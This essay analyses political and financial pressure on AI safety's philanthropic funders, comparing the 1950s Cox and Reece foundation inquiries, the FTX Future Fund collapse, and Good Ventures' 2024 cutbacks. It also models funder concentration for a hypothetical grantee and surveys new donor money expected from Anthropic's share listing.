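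Many of the critics do not share Reece's politics. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and former insider, calls the movement a dangerous cult and expects Anthropic's share listing to send it billions of dollars. The essay on two Coefficient Givings, posted on the movement's own forum, warns of a market with many sellers and few buyers, which is what grantees face when one funder dominates. Johnston suspects that the industry is behind much of the backlash but agrees that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

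The left has even adopted one of Reece's better arguments, that Congress could question foundations because taxpayers bore part of their cost. This argument does not require anyone to believe in a conspiracy. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, estimates that the public subsidises up to 73 cents of every dollar that a very rich American gives to charity, though the actual figure depends on the donor's taxes and what they give.

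The objection is therefore right about the label, but it doesn't defeat the comparison. Reece's inquiry mixed a bad argument about a hidden plan with reasonable questions about tax, disclosure and concentrated power, and the attacks on AI safety's donors do the same. The Cox committee treated its complainants better than either side usually does now. It concluded that most of them were "well-meaning and sincere" but rejected most of their allegations because the evidence did not support them.

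### Can two committees support a prediction?

The Cox and Reece committees are hardly separate cases, since they investigated the same foundations and the second inquiry grew out of dissatisfaction with the first. Yet they reached very different conclusions. A few visible donors, links between organisations and suspicion of experts were present both times, so those features alone cannot determine the outcome of an investigation. The outcome depended more on who ran the investigation and how they defined the offence.

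This is a serious problem for the second step of the argument. The effects of the hearings are also uncertain. The Rockefeller Foundation had already considered reducing Alfred Kinsey's funding before either committee existed, and nobody has measured how many other grants foundations avoided. If historians cannot say how much the hearings changed in 1954, they are a poor basis for estimating the effects of hostile posts and speeches in 2027.

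Capital Research Center quotes a foundation's view from 1979 that opinion about institutions moves in cycles, with attacks in the 1950s, good feeling through most of the 1960s and trouble in 1969 that was "not all that bad". But Wright Patman was investigating foundations from 1961, during the supposed period of good feeling. In 2023, Republicans on the House Ways and Means Committee began an inquiry into whether charities were playing a political role in elections. These cases suggest that hostility recurs, but they are too irregular to show when it will return.

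Misinformation research may be a better guide than the 1950s in some ways, since it was, like AI safety, a young field with few natural allies, and it lost funding and staff without a final ruling against it. But much of its funding came from federal grants, which the government could cancel, and the government has no such power over grants from Good Ventures.

The Cox committee predicted that existing taxes would probably stop individuals and families from creating any more very large foundations after another ten or fifteen years. The prediction was wrong, as taxes changed and new industries produced new fortunes. The Good Ventures Foundation now reports $10.1 billion in assets, more than the Ford Foundation had in 1952 even after allowing for inflation.

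The history is more useful for showing what turns hostility into law. Reece's theory of subversion produced no legislation, but Patman's complaint about tax did, after deficits had made revenue urgent and the Ford Foundation's grants had embarrassed foundations. Some of those conditions may be returning, since the House voted in 2025 to raise the tax on the largest foundations. For AI safety's donors, an embarrassing grant by one of them while Congress was looking for revenue would be a more worrying sign than more posts about "doomers".

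## How pressure on a funder reaches its grantees, and what reduces it

An attack on a donor can harm the work it funds in four ways. The money may stop. The donor may keep giving but avoid controversial grants. Grantees may keep quiet to protect their income, and partners or officials may avoid anyone the donor supports. There is good evidence of what happens when money stops and some evidence that donors become cautious, but the evidence for the other two effects is mostly anecdotal.

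### When the money stops

The clearest case is the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, which had little to do with politics. The fund opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, and its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund probably would not keep its promises.

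Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's red flags were seen in all corners of his empire* reported that about $90 million of promised grants would never arrive, a figure that came from one unnamed person. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, citing the New York Times, put FTX's gifts and promises to more than 70 AI-related organisations at over $530 million, but $500 million of that went to Anthropic, leaving only about $30 million for the others.

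Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate at Cambridge that October, counting on a single $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. The college allowed until 31 January to find other money, and Kettnaker left the next day. The news organisation ProPublica was in a better position. Fortune (2022) reported that it had received the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation when the foundation put the rest on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff they were still committed to the reporting.

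Grantees who already had their money faced claims for its return, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company reclaim some earlier payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several EA projects, paid back $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX in 2022 (*EV updates*). By spring 2024, FTX's new managers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court (Molly, *FTX Examiner Report*). They also wanted records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety (PYMNTS, *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*). Grantees could not be sure the money in their accounts was safe to spend until November 2024, when the deadline for new claims passed (*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*). The health advocacy group 1Day Sooner, for example, had $350,000 from the fund and no immediate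 plans to use it.

FTX collapsed because of fraud, so its collapse is evidence of how grantees suffer when they lose a donor, but not of how likely a political attack is to cause that loss. A subpoena would not take away the Good Ventures Foundation's money. Even losing its tax exemption would reduce its grants, not end them.

### When a funder avoids controversy

Good Ventures' withdrawal from several sub-causes in 2024 is the best evidence on donor caution, because Moskovitz discussed it in public. The foundation's statement, *An update from Good Ventures*, gave a lack of time as the reason. It said that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin", and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. The statement did not list the sub-causes, but a commenter on the EA Forum named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and "digital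 minds", which is research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern.

Moskovitz gave fuller reasons in the forum discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*. (He later deleted his account, so the comments no longer carry his name, but the replies identify many of them as his.) He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". One of the burdens he mentioned was anxiety about possible retribution for his national political work.

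That remark is direct evidence that a political threat weighed on the field's largest donor. But he gave it as an example of a burden he was willing to bear because he believed in the work. He was less willing to bear the burdens of insect welfare, a cause he was not yet convinced by. Political pressure may therefore have reduced his patience for grants he cared about less.

He also said he would not explain individual decisions because more information would create more "attack surface". He later explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who argued with every explanation he gave, rather than attacks from political opponents.

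Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, gave a less sympathetic account. Lightcone operates the forum LessWrong and lost its Good Ventures funding. In Telleen-Lawton and Van Nostrand's podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Moskovitz to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent only a written response.

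Moskovitz had already rejected "PR risk" as a summary of his motives. He also felt morally responsible for what his money paid for, and did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. A commenter on Van Nostrand's *Bandwidth rules everything around me* thought that reducing his motives to reputation left out a lot and made him look unfairly bad. Outside pressure was probably one cause among several, as with the Rockefeller Foundation and Alfred Kinsey. A donor can also drop a subject simply because he doesn't believe in it.

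The cuts were small for the donor, but cuts like these can take away most of the funding for a narrow subject that has no other large funder.

The foundation partly reversed course in October 2025, when it became open to research on digital minds again, and to a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. This implies it had been more restrictive about conservative projects before. If so, its caution may have made it easier for Republicans to call the whole network partisan.

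### What grantees leave unsaid

Moskovitz conceded in the same discussion that his decisions had "a chilling effect", though he had not intended one. He seems to have meant an effect on Open Philanthropy's own staff, and he was relying on Habryka's impression of them, so his concession is weak evidence about grantees.

There is little evidence beyond individual stories that grantees themselves hold back criticism. One biosecurity researcher, for example, would criticise the field to Politico only anonymously, for fear of losing funding. The forum discussion is some evidence against this, since people who had received Moskovitz's money, or hoped to, criticised him there at length. But Habryka, one of those critics, had already lost the funding, and the discussion would not include people who were too worried to comment.

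Researchers could anonymously survey grantees about whether they had ever softened or dropped a finding because of a funder. They could also compare how often grantees and similar groups without the funding criticise Anthropic. The effect is plausible, but its size will be unknown until someone does this research.

### Partners who keep their distance

Some organisations turned down FTX money before the scandal and so avoided any later argument over repayment. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million from the Future Fund in 2022 after checking the fund's background. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, decided against taking a $485,000 grant. Neither told Bloomberg why.

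Pressure can also spread through a shared legal structure. Effective Ventures housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the donation charity Giving What We Can, so a claim against Effective Ventures affected all of them. When it announced its settlement, it told donors that new gifts would not fund it. It then decided to turn the projects into separate organisations, which it expected to take one to two years.

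Reputations spread even more easily. Moskovitz complained that outsiders saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'", although he and Bankman-Fried (SBF) ran separate foundations. He also thought the movement was becoming less attractive to other funders.

Some managers of donor-advised funds cut off the Southern Poverty Law Center before any conviction, which shows that political pressure can reach grantees quickly. It is hard to tell how far this has happened to AI safety groups.

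### A group with a $10 million budget

An AI safety group that spends $10 million a year might get $7 million of it from one funder and the rest from many small sources. If the group has $5 million in reserve, it can cover six months of spending.

If the main funder leaves, the group is short by $7 million a year. Its reserve, equal to six months of spending, would last about 8.6 months because the other $3 million a year keeps arriving. To survive for 18 months, the group would have to cut its spending by 37% immediately. If the director spends the first six months looking for a new donor and cuts nothing, the group would have to cut spending by 55% for the following year.

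Now suppose three funders each provide a third of the $7 million. If one leaves, the group loses $2.3 million a year, and the reserve lasts about 26 months.

Having more funders makes a group much less likely to suffer a loss that could close it, but does not reduce its average loss. If each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the expected loss is $700,000 with one funder or three. With three, the chance of losing at least one rises to 27%, but the chance of losing all of them falls from 10% to 0.1%.

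That protection depends on the funders leaving for separate reasons. Suppose all three hold shares in the same AI company, the shares fall by half, and each funder halves its grant. The group loses $3.5 million a year, and its reserve lasts 17 months. If the group had also kept its reserve in those shares, the reserve would last 8.6 months, the same as if it had lost a single dominant funder.

| What happens | Income lost per year | How long the reserve lasts | Cut needed to balance the budget |
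|---|---|---|---|
| The only large funder leaves | $7.0 million | 8.6 months | 70% |
| One of three equal funders leaves | $2.3 million | 26 months | 23% |
| The shares fall by half and all three halve their grants | $3.5 million | 17 months | 35% |
| The same fall, with the reserve also in those shares | $3.5 million | 8.6 months | 35% |

If the company fails completely and all three funders stop giving, the group is back in the situation shown in the first row. A political attack on effective altruism could have a similar effect on three donors who hold no shares but all belong to that movement.

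### What each remedy costs

More donors would help with most of these problems. A group that stands to lose 23% of its income has less reason to keep quiet than one that stands to lose 70%. Open Philanthropy also expected other donors to reduce the demands on Good Ventures' time and energy, making its support more stable.

But finding donors takes work that grants often don't pay for. A commenter on the forum pointed out a typical grant covers only the cost of a project, while a growing business may spend a large part of its budget on sales. The alternative donors are also small. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.2 million. The imaginary group would need 30 grants of that average size to replace its $7 million funder.

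Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy had discouraged Lightcone's work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to attract new donors. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if Open Philanthropy's staff had done so, and that he wanted more funders too. Another commenter noted that with many donors, nobody can stop one from making a reckless grant that embarrasses the others, and that the rapid flow of FTX money had already caused such embarrassment.

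Refusing money from AI companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR also refuses gifts from the companies' employees, which meant giving up more potential funding when those employees grew rich in 2026. Groups that follow such a rule also have to compete for the same remaining donors.

Published donor lists let readers judge possible bias for themselves, but they also supply data for attacks, as they did for Nirit Weiss-Blatt's maps. After FTX collapsed, Bloomberg tried to contact each of the roughly 200 recipients listed on the Future Fund's website. Taking a list down offers little protection because reporters can use archived copies, as Reuters later did after the Future Fund's site was deleted.

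Secrecy about funding also carries a risk, because critics can fill the gaps with guesses. Kevin Bass attacked METR, which does not publish funding amounts, and not Epoch AI, which does. One case does not prove that openness is safer, but a group that publishes a full list of its funding can at least correct a false claim by citing the amount.

Editorial and research firewalls, such as the Tarbell Center's, stop a donor from changing a story or a result. They don't stop the donor from ending the funding, and the donor still gets blamed for work they cannot control. Moskovitz said people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, although he had not voted for Boudin. Good Ventures had made a grant in 2019 to a group that backed Boudin in later years, and a public statement explaining this had changed few minds.

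Government grants would bring in money that no private donor controls, but politicians can withdraw it, as happened to misinformation researchers in 2025. Private donors have also supported the public bodies that might replace them. Founders Pledge thought political support for Britain's AI Security Institute had weakened and that the government could quickly dismantle it. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, partly for polling and publicity to defend the country's AI safety work. It also directed $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI for tests that would help the European Union's AI Office enforce its rules.

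An endowment, a large sum that a group invests and draws on, best protects the group from a donor who changes his mind, but it is very expensive. If the imaginary group spent 5% of its endowment each year, it would need $140 million to produce $7 million annually, equal to twenty years of the original grant paid in advance. Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent body to choose grants, partly so that critics would stop blaming him for them. His team called this naive, and he came to agree. Habryka accepted that the blame would remain but still thought an endowment would create a truly separate funder. A larger reserve is cheaper, and another $5 million would let the group survive the loss of its main funder for 17 months instead of 8.6.

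Small donors are the hardest to intimidate, since an opponent cannot subpoena or embarrass them all. But raising $7 million a year would take 70,000 people giving $100 each, not counting the cost of finding them. Urgent appeals also tend to raise more money than cautious ones, so a group that relied on small gifts might have more reason to exaggerate the danger of AI, as critics already accuse AI safety groups of doing.

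### The new donors of 2026

The field may soon have many more donors, but a large part of their wealth is in AI companies.

Coefficient Giving's work with other donors is the least tied to those companies, at least in principle. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes 2024 as the year it began supporting other funders at scale. Those funders make the field less vulnerable if Moskovitz and Tuna change their minds. For example, when Good Ventures would not fund research on digital minds in 2024, Open Philanthropy publicly asked for others who would. But the same staff choose the grants, so an investigation of Coefficient Giving, or a mistake by its staff, could affect every donor's money.

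Habryka doubted that staff could ignore Moskovitz's interests even when spending someone else's money, because the grants would still reflect on him. Moskovitz replied that he had power only because there were no alternatives, and that he would be happy to leave the board. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects the organization to grow but not to be "overwhelmingly dominant" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

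Anthropic's giving could be far larger. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources:

| Source | Approximate value | Who decides | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company, which owns the fund | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion at about $95 a share | Mostly individual employees | For many, from spring 2027 |
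| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Each founder | Founders can sell some shares after about 180 days and the rest within a year |

None of these sources is reserved for AI safety. The early gifts that Canelakes lists include $50 million for charities around San Francisco and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic is also giving at least 400 nonprofits $10,000 each through a fellowship programme (Fortune, 2026), which is too little to make most of them dependent on the company. Still, the fund and the employees' programme together were worth about $144 billion on 23 November. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would get $1.4 billion, more than the $1 billion or so that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to it in 2026.

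The founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the listing a few weeks later it was worth $112 billion, although the founders had promised nothing new. The pledges are revocable, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had managed to "empty the safe".

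The employees' money probably does the most to spread grant decisions among more people. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 staff take part, so more than 2,500 people could choose different causes, a big change for a field where few people now choose the grants. But they share an employer, and many will want to own its shares for years. Woo reported in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities have already begun to approach AI staff with ties to effective altruism. A group that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason to avoid offending them, even if nobody asks it to.

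The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become another very large donor to the field, one outside both Anthropic and effective altruism. It received about 26% of the company in a restructuring in October 2025 and promised $25 billion, some of it for work on making society more resilient to AI. But a safety group that used the foundation's money to assess OpenAI would depend on the company's controlling owner, a closer tie than the one Bass alleged between METR and Anthropic.

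Money from both Anthropic and OpenAI would leave the field less exposed to trouble at either company, because total giving could stay steady even if Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI. It would help much less if investors lost confidence in AI companies generally.

Like Moskovitz and Tuna, the new donors could reduce that danger by selling their shares early. A grantee can also protect itself by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them and asking for several years of funding in advance.
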